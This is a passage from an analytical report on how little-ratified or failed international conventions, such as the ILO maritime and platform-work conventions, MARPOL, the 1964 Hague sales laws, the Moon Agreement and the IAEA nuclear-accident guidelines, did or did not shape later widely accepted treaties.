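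The link back to 1958 is weaker. An eight-hour day was a common demand long before the ILO existed. The overtime rate of one and a quarter times basic pay is more distinctive, and so is setting a worldwide minimum wage at sea through the monthly pay of one rank. These are the most recognisable parts of the failed conventions, and they lasted for decades without becoming binding. Both are still in the 2006 text, but only in its guidelines, and a separate ILO body now updates the wage figure.

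The new limits are also looser than they look. A state can either cap work at 72 hours a week or guarantee 77 hours of rest, which leaves up to 91 hours for work. Seafarers gained an enforceable maximum, but it was far above the eight-hour day that the earlier conventions had treated as normal.

In 1995 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, amended its convention on training and watchkeeping to require ten hours of rest in any 24 for crew on watch, in no more than two periods, one of at least six hours. The ILO's Convention No. 180 contained the same daily rule a year later. Part of what looks like No. 180's influence on a later labour convention may therefore have come from the IMO's safety rule on crew fatigue.

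### How the 2006 convention won ratifications

The Maritime Labour Convention differed from its predecessors mainly in its form and enforcement. Its short articles and regulations set out rights and principles, and its code gives the details. Part A of the code is binding and Part B is guidance. The wage figure was in Part B, so a government that disliked it no longer had to refuse the whole treaty. A state could also meet Part A through different national rules if they were substantially equivalent.

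The code is easier to amend than an ordinary treaty because changes can take effect unless enough states object. The IMO already used this method for treaties such as MARPOL, its convention on pollution from ships. It lets a minimum standard that needs regular updating avoid the problems that the conventions of the 1940s and 1950s had. The ILO later described a proposal to include an accelerated amendment procedure in its platform-work standards too, because the technology would change.

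The convention's enforcement gave governments a commercial reason to join. A ship of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages must carry a certificate showing that the country where it is registered has inspected working and living conditions on board. Inspectors in foreign ports can check the certificate and detain the ship if they find serious breaches. They examine records of the crew's hours of rest, signed by each seafarer and by the master or someone acting for the master. Countries that have joined must also ensure that ships from countries that have not joined get no better treatment.

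Before 2006, a shipping registry that sold its flag to foreign owners lost little by staying out of a labour convention, and might even attract owners by doing so. Once port states began inspecting every ship, owners would want a flag that issued a recognised certificate. Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama, all large registries of this kind, were among the first states to ratify the 2006 Maritime Labour Convention. Their early support helped to meet the threshold for entry into force, which was 30 states with a third of the world's shipping tonnage.

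In the bargaining game, the certificate lowered the value of staying outside. Familiarity with the old conventions could not have done this, so although the old texts helped supply the content, they do not explain the ratifications.

### A little-ratified convention in court

Convention No. 169 (1989), on indigenous and tribal peoples, has been in force since 1991 but has only 24 ratifications, 15 of them from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its best-known duty, in Article 6, is for governments to consult these peoples in good faith about measures that may affect them directly, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent.

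Courts in the region enforced the duty to consult. In 1997 Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on the convention when it ordered consultation with the U'wa people over oil exploration on their land. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights used it in the Sarayaku people's case against Ecuador. The court described the obligation to consult as a general principle of international law. If other courts agree, the obligation would also apply to states that never ratified the convention.

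Both Colombia and Ecuador had ratified No. 169, though, so these judgments mainly show courts applying a treaty to its parties. A better test of wider influence is the Inter-American Court's 2007 judgment against Suriname, which had not ratified it. The judges still found that Suriname had to consult the Saramaka people and, for large projects, obtain their consent. They based these duties on the American Convention on Human Rights and two UN human rights treaties, so they didn't need No. 169, though it may have made the result easier to imagine.

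The UN General Assembly adopted its *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* in the same year, by 143 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, and none of them had ratified No. 169. The two texts clearly overlap on relocation. Under the convention, governments should move people from their land only with their free and informed consent, but can proceed without it after following certain legal procedures. The declaration uses nearly the same phrase but adds "prior" and drops the exception.

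A UN working group had started drafting the declaration in 1985, four years before the ILO adopted No. 169. Some of the same advocates followed both processes, and ideas probably moved in both directions. A binding text with few parties came before a non-binding one with many supporters, which is the reverse of the order that advocates of soft law usually hope for. The declaration went further than the convention on consent and self-determination, and probably could do so because governments took on no treaty obligations by voting for it.

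### Did national law and unions do the work?

A sceptic could doubt that conventions few countries ratified contributed much to the spread of labour standards. On this view, unions won shorter hours through strikes and bargaining, parliaments turned the results into law, and the ILO recorded what was already happening.

The ILO's first convention, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* of 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. It entered into force in 1921, but the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan never ratified it. Labour ministers from five countries met in London in 1926 to agree on what the convention meant, but Britain still did not ratify it. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany also did so.

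Shorter hours spread despite the low number of ratifications. Germany introduced the eight-hour day in 1918, and France legislated for it in April 1919, months before the Conference first met. Many British workers obtained a 48-hour week through collective agreements in 1919, but Britain had no general legal limit for adult men until 1998, when it implemented a European directive with a 48-hour limit. The directive refers to ILO principles on working time, but its limit is an average that includes overtime, unlike the 1919 limit.

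The shared number is also weak evidence of the convention's influence, because the peace treaty that created the ILO had already named an eight-hour day or a 48-hour week as the goal, and labour movements had campaigned for the eight-hour day for decades. On the available evidence, the sceptic is mostly right about the industrial countries that refused to ratify.

The forty-hour week is slightly stronger evidence that a convention few countries ratified can be a marker for a later text. Only 15 states ever ratified the 1935 convention that set out the forty-hour week as a principle. In 1962 the Conference adopted a recommendation on reducing hours that named the convention and described forty hours as a social standard that countries could reach in stages. The convention was clearly a marker for the recommendation, but the recommendation was non-binding, and there is little sign that either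 text caused the forty-hour laws and agreements that followed.

In the maritime case, the sceptic has a good explanation for the timing. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, has campaigned since 1948 against owners who register ships abroad to avoid labour rules. It could organise port boycotts and bargain directly with owners. In 2001, shipowners' and seafarers' organisations agreed in Geneva to merge the old conventions into one, five years before governments voted on the result. Without that agreement, another revision could easily have failed, as four had before.

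It is harder to explain the content of the binding rules by union strength alone. In 1998 European shipowners and unions made an agreement on seafarers' hours, and the EU turned it into a directive the next year. The agreement used the limits in Convention No. 180, which too few countries had ratified for it to be in force. These limits were at most 14 hours of work a day and 72 a week, or at least 10 hours of rest a day and 77 a week. The unions had the bargaining power, and the ILO had already settled numbers that both sides could accept. Without No. 180, strong unions would very probably have won some limit on hours, but not necessarily these particular limits.

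The same can't be said of the four earlier conventions. They kept the subject on the ILO's agenda, which mattered in 1996, and passed on an overtime rate and a way of setting wages. But nothing suggests that seafarers' hours would have gone unregulated without them.

### The 2026 convention on platform work

Few countries have ratified the ILO's newest convention because it is only months old. Convention No. 193 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, drivers and online freelancers. Its rules on automated systems make it relevant to AI. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, describes it as the first binding international labour instrument with express rights concerning automated systems at work.

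The ILO began work on the platform work convention in March 2023 with a review of gaps in existing standards, and negotiations followed in June 2025 and June 2026, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reported that the Conference adopted the convention on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

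The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it. RIPESS (2026), a network for the solidarity economy, named eleven governments that abstained, including Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Bot Populi, a digital policy magazine, counted fourteen, including Australia, Canada and Japan, which RIPESS did not list. Those three would account for the difference, so RIPESS may have missed them.

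Suppose a delivery platform's software deactivates a rider's account. Under Article 13, the platform should have told the rider before the work began that it used automated systems, and how far they affected working conditions or access to work. Under Article 15, the rider can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm working arrangements or access to work. The rider can also request a review, "as appropriate", of a decision to withhold pay, suspend or deactivate the account, or end the engagement. Article 17 prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. Article 16 covers personal data, which workers may ask to see, correct or erase.

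States have a lot of room in how they apply these rights. Article 15 calls for "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision, because a second automated check would rely on the same data and logic. Bot Populi argues that a narrow reading could allow staff to rubber-stamp the software's decisions. De Stefano's interpretation fits the word "review" better, but he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and the text gives some support to a government that wants the narrow reading. De Stefano also considers self-employed workers covered, with room for adaptation, while Bot Populi says a clause about taking employment status into account leaves this in doubt.

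Several proposals fell during the negotiations:

- Employers wanted to leave algorithmic management out altogether. According to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026), they argued that regulating technology was outside the ILO's mandate and that disclosure would expose commercial information. The United States supported them. They lost on the main point, but won a clause that requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.
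- The final text has no presumption that platform workers are employees. Under Article 9, states must instead ensure correct classification, guided mainly by the facts of the work.
- Several transparency provisions in the draft recommendation did not reach the convention, as Bot Populi notes.
- De Stefano had written a draft convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation, with procedures for impact assessment and for bargaining over automated systems. The adopted text has no equivalent procedures.

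The coverage leaves it unclear whether the recommendation meant to accompany the convention has been adopted. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), published the day after the vote, described it as supplementing the convention. Derechos Digitales wrote two weeks later that delegates had moved several provisions into the recommendation and then left it pending. The later account is more specific and probably right. If so, some of the more detailed rules are not yet in any adopted text, even a non-binding one.

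Future researchers will have trouble tracing the clauses on automated decisions. De Stefano reports that Articles 14, 15 and 17 came from closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons, so they have a thinner negotiating record than the rest. The EU had also adopted a directive on platform work in 2024, with its own rules on algorithmic management. If a later AI treaty includes a right to a written explanation and human review, its drafters could have taken the idea from either text.

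Some officials are already using No. 193 as a reference. El Suburbano Digital's *La Provincia ratifica el compromiso para regular el trabajo en plataformas* reported that the labour minister of Buenos Aires province said his ministry had drafted a platform-work bill in line with the convention. Argentina's national government had abstained in June. The ILO has urged Serbia to align its labour law with both the convention and the EU directive, 24-ore's *Organizata Ndërkombëtare e Punës* reported. A bill that cites the convention is modest evidence of influence, since the province might have legislated anyway, but it shows that a text can serve as a marker before any country ratifies it.

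News coverage up to late October 2026 recorded no ratifications of Convention No. 193. Mauritius says it favours ratifying and is checking the convention against its own law, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*. Four months after adoption is too soon to judge. Modern Diplomacy's *Uruguay first to ratify ILO Violence and Harassment Convention* (2020) shows that No. 190 received its first ratification only after a year, and it now has 54. Governments that voted against No. 193 must still submit it to their competent authorities by June 2027, or by December 2027 at the latest.

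Latin America may be the region most likely to ratify No. 193. It supplied most of the ratifications of No. 169 and, by ABC Color's count, about half of those of the domestic workers' convention. Transport unions there have started a campaign for No. 193. iProfesional's *Trabajadores de Uber y Rappi lanzan plan de lucha regional* describes it as a week of protests ending with a petition to the Mexican government. But Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay all abstained in June, so support from governments that ratified earlier conventions isn't assured.

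## When did little-ratified treaties in other fields lead to widely accepted ones?

Most treaties have nothing like the ILO's system of asking governments why they have not ratified, so a text that few states accept can drop out of use. Few states ratified the 1973 convention on pollution from ships or the 1964 laws on international sales, but each led to a treaty with around a hundred parties or more. Treaties on the Moon and on ship registration never overcame this problem, and rules for fishing vessels took almost fifty years to do so.

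### How tanker accidents rescued MARPOL

The 1973 convention, MARPOL, was a rewrite of a 1954 convention. The earlier one had banned ships from dumping oily waste near land, because crews used to wash out cargo tanks and pump the dirty water into the sea. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground near the English Channel and spilled 120,000 tons of crude oil. Two years later the IMO decided to replace the 1954 text. IMO's *MARPOL* (1998), a history for the convention's 25th anniversary, records that 71 countries attended the 1973 conference, which put much of the old text into an annex on oil.

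The new convention had five annexes. A state that ratified had to accept the first two, on oil and liquid chemicals, but could leave out those on packaged goods, sewage and garbage. To enter into force, the convention had to be ratified by 15 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified, and together they had less than 1%. Even 15 states with fleets of that size would have had less than 5%.

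The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany, all big shipping nations, signed the treaty in 1974, according to ECOLEX's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*, an entry in an environmental law database. For some governments, the main obstacle to ratifying it was the chemicals annex, which raised technical problems they had not solved. They could not accept the oil rules without also accepting this annex.

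A series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977, mostly in or near American waters, put the 1973 convention back on the agenda. The Argo Merchant, for example, ran aground off Massachusetts and threatened beach resorts and an important fishing ground. In May 1977 the United States asked the IMO's Council to consider stricter rules. A conference of 61 states met in February 1978 and adopted a protocol to the convention.

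The protocol absorbed the older treaty, so a state could accept both in one step. It also freed parties from the chemicals annex for the first three years after entry into force, but it tightened the oil rules. An empty tanker takes on seawater as ballast to stay stable, and water held in the cargo tanks picks up oil that can end up in the sea. The 1973 text required separate ballast tanks on new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tonnes, a measure of how much a ship can carry. The protocol lowered the threshold to 20,000 tonnes for tankers carrying crude oil and 30,000 for those carrying refined products.

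The combined treaty entered into force on 2 October 1983. By December 2025, 162 states with 98.89% of the world's shipping tonnage had joined, according to the encyclopedia article *International Maritime Organization*. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025) lists MARPOL among the treaties that apply to virtually the entire merchant fleet.

The later protocol incorporated the text of the 1973 convention, but the convention probably wasn't the main reason that states ratified. The accidents created demand for new rules. According to the IMO, the United States also made clear that it would write the new rules into its own law, which encouraged other maritime nations to ratify so that their shipowners stayed competitive. The United States would probably have obtained some international rules on tankers even without the earlier convention.

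The 1973 text seems to have made the most difference for garbage and packaged chemicals. The accidents created no obvious pressure to regulate either, yet the annexes on them entered into force in 1988 and 1992, respectively. Without that text, the rules might have covered only oil.

The 1973 conference rejected an American proposal for double bottoms on tankers. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States required double hulls on tankers calling at its ports, and in 1992 IMO members added double hulls, or an equally protective design, to MARPOL. States can therefore later accept a stronger form of a clause they once refused, although here the new American law explains the timing better than the old proposal does.

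MARPOL is a fairly easy test of the idea that unpopular texts become markers for later agreements, because the same organisation revised its own treaty within five years and many of the governments whose support it needed had already signed. It is good evidence that a stalled treaty can recover, but weaker evidence that a rejected one can shape its replacement.

### How the 1964 sales laws became a UN convention

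The Hague sales laws are a better test, because whole groups of countries had no intention of ratifying them. The main sales law entered into force in August 1972, eight years after its adoption, according to LegaCarta. Seven of its nine parties were European, and the others were Israel and Gambia. Even the British ratification meant little, because Britain declared that the law would apply only if the parties to a contract chose it. Bergsten, a former UNCITRAL official, writes in the lecture *Thirty-five years of the United Nations Convention on Contracts* that there is no record of any British party doing so.

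The United States joined the work only at the final conference in 1964, too late to influence it. Its delegates proposed many amendments to suit common law countries, whose legal systems derive from England's. In *Background to U.S. Participation in United Nations Convention on Contracts*, Landau, a lawyer who advised the American side, writes that most of the amendments failed because they would have required major changes to a draft dating from 1956.

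UNCITRAL took up the Hague laws at its first session in 1968. The UN's Secretary-General asked all governments whether they planned to ratify, and why. Most of those that replied said that they did not, usually because the laws in their existing form were unsuitable for worldwide use. Bergsten identifies three groups of refusers:

- Common law countries had mostly been absent from the drafting, and the laws followed the civil law tradition of continental Europe.
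- Many developing countries had only just become independent and had taken no part in the preparatory work.
- Of the socialist countries that ran foreign trade through the state, only Hungary had attended the 1964 conference.

UNCITRAL learned from these answers whom to include as well as what to change. It set up a working group to find out which changes to the existing texts "might render them capable of wider acceptance", or whether it needed a new text. CISG-online's *Travaux préparatoires of the CISG* dates the main drafting to 1970–1978. The group held nine sessions, seven on sales law and two on contract formation.

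By 1975 the group had made so many changes that it recommended presenting the drafts as UNCITRAL's own. The commission later merged them into one convention and let states exclude either of the two main parts. This option was meant for the Nordic countries, which liked the rules on sales but not those on forming contracts. They excluded the rules on forming contracts when they ratified, but have since withdrawn those declarations.

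The new convention also included the sales rules in its own text, so states no longer had to enact a separate uniform law. Under Article 99, a state that joined had to leave the Hague conventions, as CISG-online notes. This kept the old rules from competing with the new ones among the states that had accepted the Hague conventions.

A conference in Vienna adopted the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods in April 1980. The convention needed ten parties to enter into force. Lesotho was the first, in June 1981. China, Italy and the United States ratified together in December 1986, and the convention entered into force on 1 January 1988. UNCITRAL now lists 97 parties, including seven of the nine states that had ratified the 1964 sales law. The other two, Britain and Gambia, have not joined, nor have India, Indonesia and South Africa.

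### One clause that survived and one that changed

Article 74 of the 1980 convention repeats, almost word for word, the rule on damages in Article 82 of the 1964 sales law. Under that rule, a party that breaks a contract owes the other party's loss, including lost profit, but only up to the loss it should have foreseen when they made the contract. If a seller delivers a factory machine a month late, the buyer can claim the ordinary profit the machine would have earned that month. The buyer probably can't claim for an unusually lucrative order lost because of the delay, unless the seller knew or should have known about it.

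Pace Law School describes the two provisions as substantively identical and points to a study comparing a German ruling on the old clause with an American ruling on the new one. But the rule is much older than either text. The French civil code of 1804 limited damages to foreseeable loss, and an English court adopted a similar limit in 1854. The closely matching wording shows that the drafters copied the 1964 clause, but a treaty written from scratch would quite likely have included some version of the rule.

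The rule on cancelling a contract early changed more. Article 76 of the 1964 law let a party cancel if, before the date "fixed" for performance, it was clear that the other side would commit a fundamental breach. UNCITRAL's working group referred this and nearby articles to five countries: the United States, France, Hungary, Iran and Japan. Allan Farnsworth, the American member, proposed removing "fixed" so that the rule would also cover contracts without an exact date. France agreed, Hungary wanted to delete the article, and Iran and Japan sent no comments.

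Article 72(1) of the 1980 convention kept the rule but dropped the word "fixed". The Vienna conference added a safeguard: a party that plans to cancel must, if time allows, give reasonable notice so that the other side can offer adequate assurance that it will perform. Notice is unnecessary if the other side has already declared that it will not perform. A buyer who hears in April that a supplier may be unable to deliver in June would normally have to write first, and the supplier could respond with a bank guarantee.

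American influence explains some of these changes. Landau quotes a letter from an American official who credited his country's proposals for much of the result, though he was not a neutral judge. But John Honnold, an American delegate in 1964, had seen first-hand why the old text did not suit common law countries. He became UNCITRAL's secretary as the sales work began, and Bergsten calls his influence substantial.

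American critics had severely attacked the 1964 law, but the working group still went through it article by article and kept much of its content. The United States, despite its power, had to negotiate from a draft it disliked, which is good evidence that the draft mattered.

### A river convention that a court cited before any state ratified it

The UN Watercourses Convention covers uses of shared rivers and lakes other than navigation, such as irrigation and hydropower. The General Assembly adopted it in May 1997 by 103 votes to 3, with China, Turkey and Burundi against. According to the International Water Law Project's *Status of the Watercourses Convention* (2020), it needed 35 ratifications or equivalent acts to enter into force. It did not enter into force until August 2014.

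The International Court of Justice cited the convention four months after its adoption, in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river's flow onto its own territory. The court held that putting this diversion into operation was unlawful because it deprived Hungary of an equitable and reasonable share of the river.

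The court cited a 1929 judgment that states along a navigable river share a community of interest in it. It held that modern law had strengthened this principle for other uses of rivers, and pointed to the adoption of the 1997 convention as evidence. It also quoted the convention's Article 5, on equitable and reasonable use. No state had yet ratified the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* dates Finland's ratification, one of the earliest, to January 1998.

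The court could probably have reached the same result without the convention. For decades, lawyers had argued for equitable use of rivers, and UN legal experts had worked on the draft since the 1970s, partly to record existing rules. The convention gave the judges a recent text with broad political support, but that support came from a vote, not from ratifications.

A 2022 judgment by the International Court of Justice, in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala river, suggests that a treaty's influence on customary law has limits. Neither state was a party to the UN Watercourses Convention, but both accepted that many of its provisions reflected customary law. They disagreed about Article 11, which requires states to exchange information and consult about the possible effects of planned projects. The court found no general practice to support treating that article as custom,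 so both countries were bound by the general principle but not by this more specific procedure.

The convention also influenced a regional treaty. In 2000 the Southern African Development Community rewrote its protocol on shared rivers to follow the UN text closely, and the new version entered into force in 2003. The region had therefore used the UN text as a draft long before the convention took effect. Botswana, which hosts the Community's headquarters, joined the UN convention only in January 2026. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, shows three accessions since mid-2024, bringing the total to about forty.

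### The Moon Agreement

The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979 without a vote, and it entered into force in July 1984 after five ratifications. Its central provision, Article 11, calls the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime under which they share the benefits equitably.

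The United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined the Moon Agreement. In the United States, supporters of space settlement campaigned against it because they feared it would block private mining. By early 2024, after Saudi Arabia had withdrawn, the agreement had 17 parties. These include Australia and the Netherlands, but no country that has launched its own astronauts.

Like the Moon Agreement, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea described resources, in this case those of the deep seabed, as common heritage, and most industrial countries objected to its mining rules. A 1994 agreement changed those rules, and most of the objectors then joined, though the United States still has not. Governments had strong reasons to revise the convention because it also settled navigation rights and fishing zones. They had less reason to revise the Moon Agreement, since much of its other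 content repeated the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, to which the space powers already belonged, and nobody was ready to mine the Moon.

When governments returned to the subject, they moved away from the Moon Agreement. A 2015 American law gave US citizens rights over resources they extract in space. In 2020 a presidential order rejected any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed later that year, state that extraction is not in itself a claim to territory. More than fifty states have since signed, including some parties to the Moon Agreement. The Moon Agreement may have shaped these documents as a position to argue against, but no widely accepted agreement on space has adopted its main idea.

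### The convention on ship registration

International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, but the main treaties on the law of the sea do not define it. In the early 1980s, many developing countries wanted a strict definition, which would have ended the open registries that let foreign owners register ships with few conditions. They sought one through the UN's trade and development body, and a conference in Geneva adopted a convention in February 1986.

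By then the negotiators had weakened the central duty. A flag state had to ensure either that its nationals took part in owning its ships or that they made up a "satisfactory part" of the crews, and the state largely decided how much was enough. To enter into force, the convention needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, but forty years later it has only about fifteen parties.

Here the concessions came before the treaty was adopted, and they won it little support. Countries that wanted to end open registries no longer had much to gain from ratifying, while shipowning countries and most of the registries were content with the existing law. Liberia, which runs one of the largest open registries, did join in 2005, which is evidence against the idea that the terms were still too strict for states with open registries.

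Later agreements raised shipping standards without defining the "genuine link" required between a ship and its flag state. Port inspections apply to ships regardless of who owns them, and the Maritime Labour Convention takes the same approach. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries cannot use the absence of a link to challenge a ship's registration. There is little sign that the 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships influenced these developments.

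### Fifty years of rules for fishing vessels

Most international safety rules for merchant ships do not cover fishing vessels. In 1977 a conference at Torremolinos, in Spain, adopted a convention for fishing vessels at least 24 metres long, covering matters such as stability, fire protection and radio equipment. It never entered into force. Governments revised it in 1993 with a protocol that would enter into force once 15 states with 14,000 vessels between them had joined. Enough states eventually joined, but they had far too few vessels.

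In 1997, without waiting for the protocol to take effect, the European Union adopted a directive that applied its technical rules, with some changes, to member states' larger fishing vessels. The failed treaty's rules thus became binding law in a group of states, even though the countries with the world's biggest fishing fleets had not accepted the treaty.

In 2012 the IMO held another conference, in Cape Town. SAnews' *Praise for SA in helping secure fishing agreement* (2012) reported that Asian and European states could not agree on the conditions for entry into force, and that a South African team led by Captain Nigel Campbell helped broker a compromise. The resulting Cape Town Agreement needed 22 states with 3,600 vessels to enter into force, about a quarter of the number of vessels the 1993 protocol required. It also let governments phase in some equipment rules over five or ten years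 and exempt certain vessels that fish only in national waters.

Even with these easier terms, the Cape Town Agreement took more than a decade to meet its conditions for entry into force. In 2019 nearly fifty states signed a non-binding declaration promising to bring it into force by October 2022. They missed that deadline by more than three years, although the number of parties roughly doubled after the declaration. Argentina's accession on 24 February 2026 met the conditions, bringing the total to 28 states with 3,754 vessels, according to IMO (2026). Britain has since ratified the agreement, according to Baird Maritime's *UK ratifies IMO Cape Town Agreement on fishing vessel safety*. It will enter into force on 24 February 2027, according to *Global regulatory framework for fishing vessels safety in force from 24 February* by DNV, a company that certifies ships.

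This success came late and is limited so far. According to the IMO, there are more than 45,000 fishing vessels of this length worldwide, so the 28 states account for about 8% of them. Their share of vessels that work on the high seas, which are the main ones counted toward the threshold, is probably higher. Japan and South Korea are on the IMO's list of parties, but China, which has the largest distant-water fleet, is not.

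### What separated the successes from the failures

| Early text | Acceptance | Who stayed out | What prompted a revision | What the revision conceded | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL (1973) | 3 ratifications by 1976, under 1% of tonnage | The main shipping nations, though many had signed | Tanker accidents in 1976–77 | Three-year delay for the chemicals annex | 10 years; 5½ from the 1978 protocol |
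| Hague sales laws (1964) | 9 ratifications each | Most common law, developing and state-trading countries | UNCITRAL's survey of governments | Extensive redrafting and the option to exclude a part | 8 years; the replacement took nearly 8 more after 1980 |
| Watercourses Convention (1997) | None when the court cited it; about 40 parties now | China and Turkey, among many others | No revision | Nothing | 17 years |
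| Moon Agreement (1979) | 17 parties by early 2024 | The United States, Russia and China | No revision | Nothing | 4½ years |
| Ship-registration convention (1986) | About 15 parties | Most large registries and shipowning countries | No revision | Nothing after adoption | Not in force after 40 years |
| Torremolinos convention (1977) | Too few vessels, also under the 1993 protocol | Many states with large fleets | Repeated failure to meet the threshold | Lower threshold, phased rules and exemptions | Nearly 50 years; 14 from the 2012 agreement |

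The Moon Agreement took effect faster than any of the other treaties, but it has had perhaps the least success with the states that matter most. It needed only five ratifications, whereas the 1973 shipping convention needed ratification by states with half the world's shipping tonnage. How quickly a treaty takes effect is therefore a poor measure of how widely it is accepted, and an even poorer measure of its influence.

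The type of objection seems to matter more. Reluctant governments could accept most of MARPOL if they had more time for one annex, and the Nordic countries could join the sales convention without one of its parts. The disputes over the Moon Agreement and the ship registration convention were about the central rule. Removing common heritage from the Moon Agreement would have left its supporters with little reason to want it, and the vague version of the genuine link in the ship registration convention suggests that weakening a central rule has a similar effect.

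A crisis can help but isn't necessary. The tanker accidents made MARPOL urgent, much as Chernobyl later did for rules on nuclear accidents, but no disaster prompted the sales convention. MARPOL and the sales convention each had an organisation willing to reopen the text, and both had American support by the time they succeeded. The fishing rules also had an organisation behind them, but no powerful state that could put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage, which may be part of the reason they took so long.

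### Why lists of successes mislead

Successful treaties leave far more records than failed ones. Bergsten thinks no area of international law is as thoroughly documented as the UN sales convention, which has translated judgments, digests and a large academic literature. The IMO wrote about MARPOL's early troubles for an anniversary, but few people have a similar reason to write the history of the ship-registration convention.

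Researchers also tend to start from a successful treaty and look backwards. If, for example, 12 of 60 little-ratified treaties had led to widely accepted ones, the success rate would be one in five, but a researcher who looked only at the 12 later treaties would find a neglected predecessor every time. Even that one-in-five rate would not prove that the early treaties helped, because states might have reached widely accepted treaties just as often on comparable subjects that had no earlier text.

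Failures are hard to count because some treaties are only slow to succeed. A count in 1976 would have included MARPOL as a failure, and a count in January 2026 would have included the fishing-vessel rules. The Moon Agreement could still influence a later treaty if mining on the Moon becomes practical. Waiting longer before counting raises the apparent success rate, but it also gives other causes more time to bring about the later agreement.

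One way to reduce the bias is to look at every convention from a single organisation. UNCITRAL (2026) lists twelve of its own, and four of them, from 1988, 1991, 2001 and 2008, were still not in force on 1 September 2026. This is only a rough check, since it measures whether the treaties took effect and not whether later drafters used them, but a third is a large share for the body that produced the widely ratified sales convention.

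The 1988 convention on bills of exchange and promissory notes is a useful comparison with the sales convention. A 1912 convention on the same subject never entered into force, partly because of the First World War, but Bergsten records that it served as the basis for League of Nations conventions in 1930 and 1931. Britain, the United States and the other common law countries did not join those. UNCITRAL then tried to reconcile common law and civil law, as it was also doing for sales. The United States, Canada and the Soviet Union signed the 1988 convention but never ratified it. After almost four decades, it has five of the ten parties it needs to enter into force.

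## How have voluntary codes between states become treaties?

Governments also agree on codes they never intend to ratify. Two voluntary codes, one on nuclear accidents and one on trade in dangerous chemicals, still supplied much of the content of treaties that well over a hundred states have joined. A third code, on how states should behave in cyberspace, has stayed voluntary since 2015, although the UN General Assembly endorsed it without a vote.

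### Guidelines that were ready before Chernobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert material to weapons, had worked on accident plans since 1959. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's 1987 overview of the agency's treaties, mentions a Nordic assistance agreement from 1963 and model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. Even so, in 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA in a questionnaire that they might need outside help after a major radiation accident.

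Experts from 22 states met for five days in April 1983 and drafted what became the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A second group, from 19 states including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in May 1984 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

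Governments could use the assistance guidelines as a model for regional or bilateral agreements, or two governments could accept the terms immediately after an accident. The reporting guidelines were for neighbouring states that wanted to coordinate their plans. Neither text was a draft for a worldwide treaty. A state that used the assistance guidelines was not obliged to request or provide help.

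On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The IAEA's board called for two treaties. According to Watanabe, experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks. The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September 1986.

The two nuclear accident treaties each needed the consent of only three states to take effect. The one on notification did so in October 1986 and the one on assistance in February 1987. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reports 136 parties to the notification treaty, and its *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* reports 131 to the assistance treaty. Both totals include four international organisations.

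### What the drafters kept and what they changed

The treaty texts appear in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and its *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Side by side with the guidelines, the main clauses look like this:

| Subject | Guidelines (1984 and 1985) | Conventions (September 1986) |
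|---|---|---|
| What to report | An actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same test, with the same phrase |
| Whom to tell | Neighbouring states, "forthwith" | Any state the release may physically affect, and the IAEA, "forthwith" |
| What to tell them | Facility, time, nature of the accident, features of the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | The same items, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
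| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Joint planning | Shared exercises, compatible protective measures, plans for evacuation across borders | No duty; states may make their own arrangements |
| Control of foreign helpers | The requesting state directs; the helpers' own leader keeps operational control | The same division |
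| Cost of help | The requesting state pays unless the two agree otherwise | Helpers may offer free help, and must weigh the needs of developing countries |
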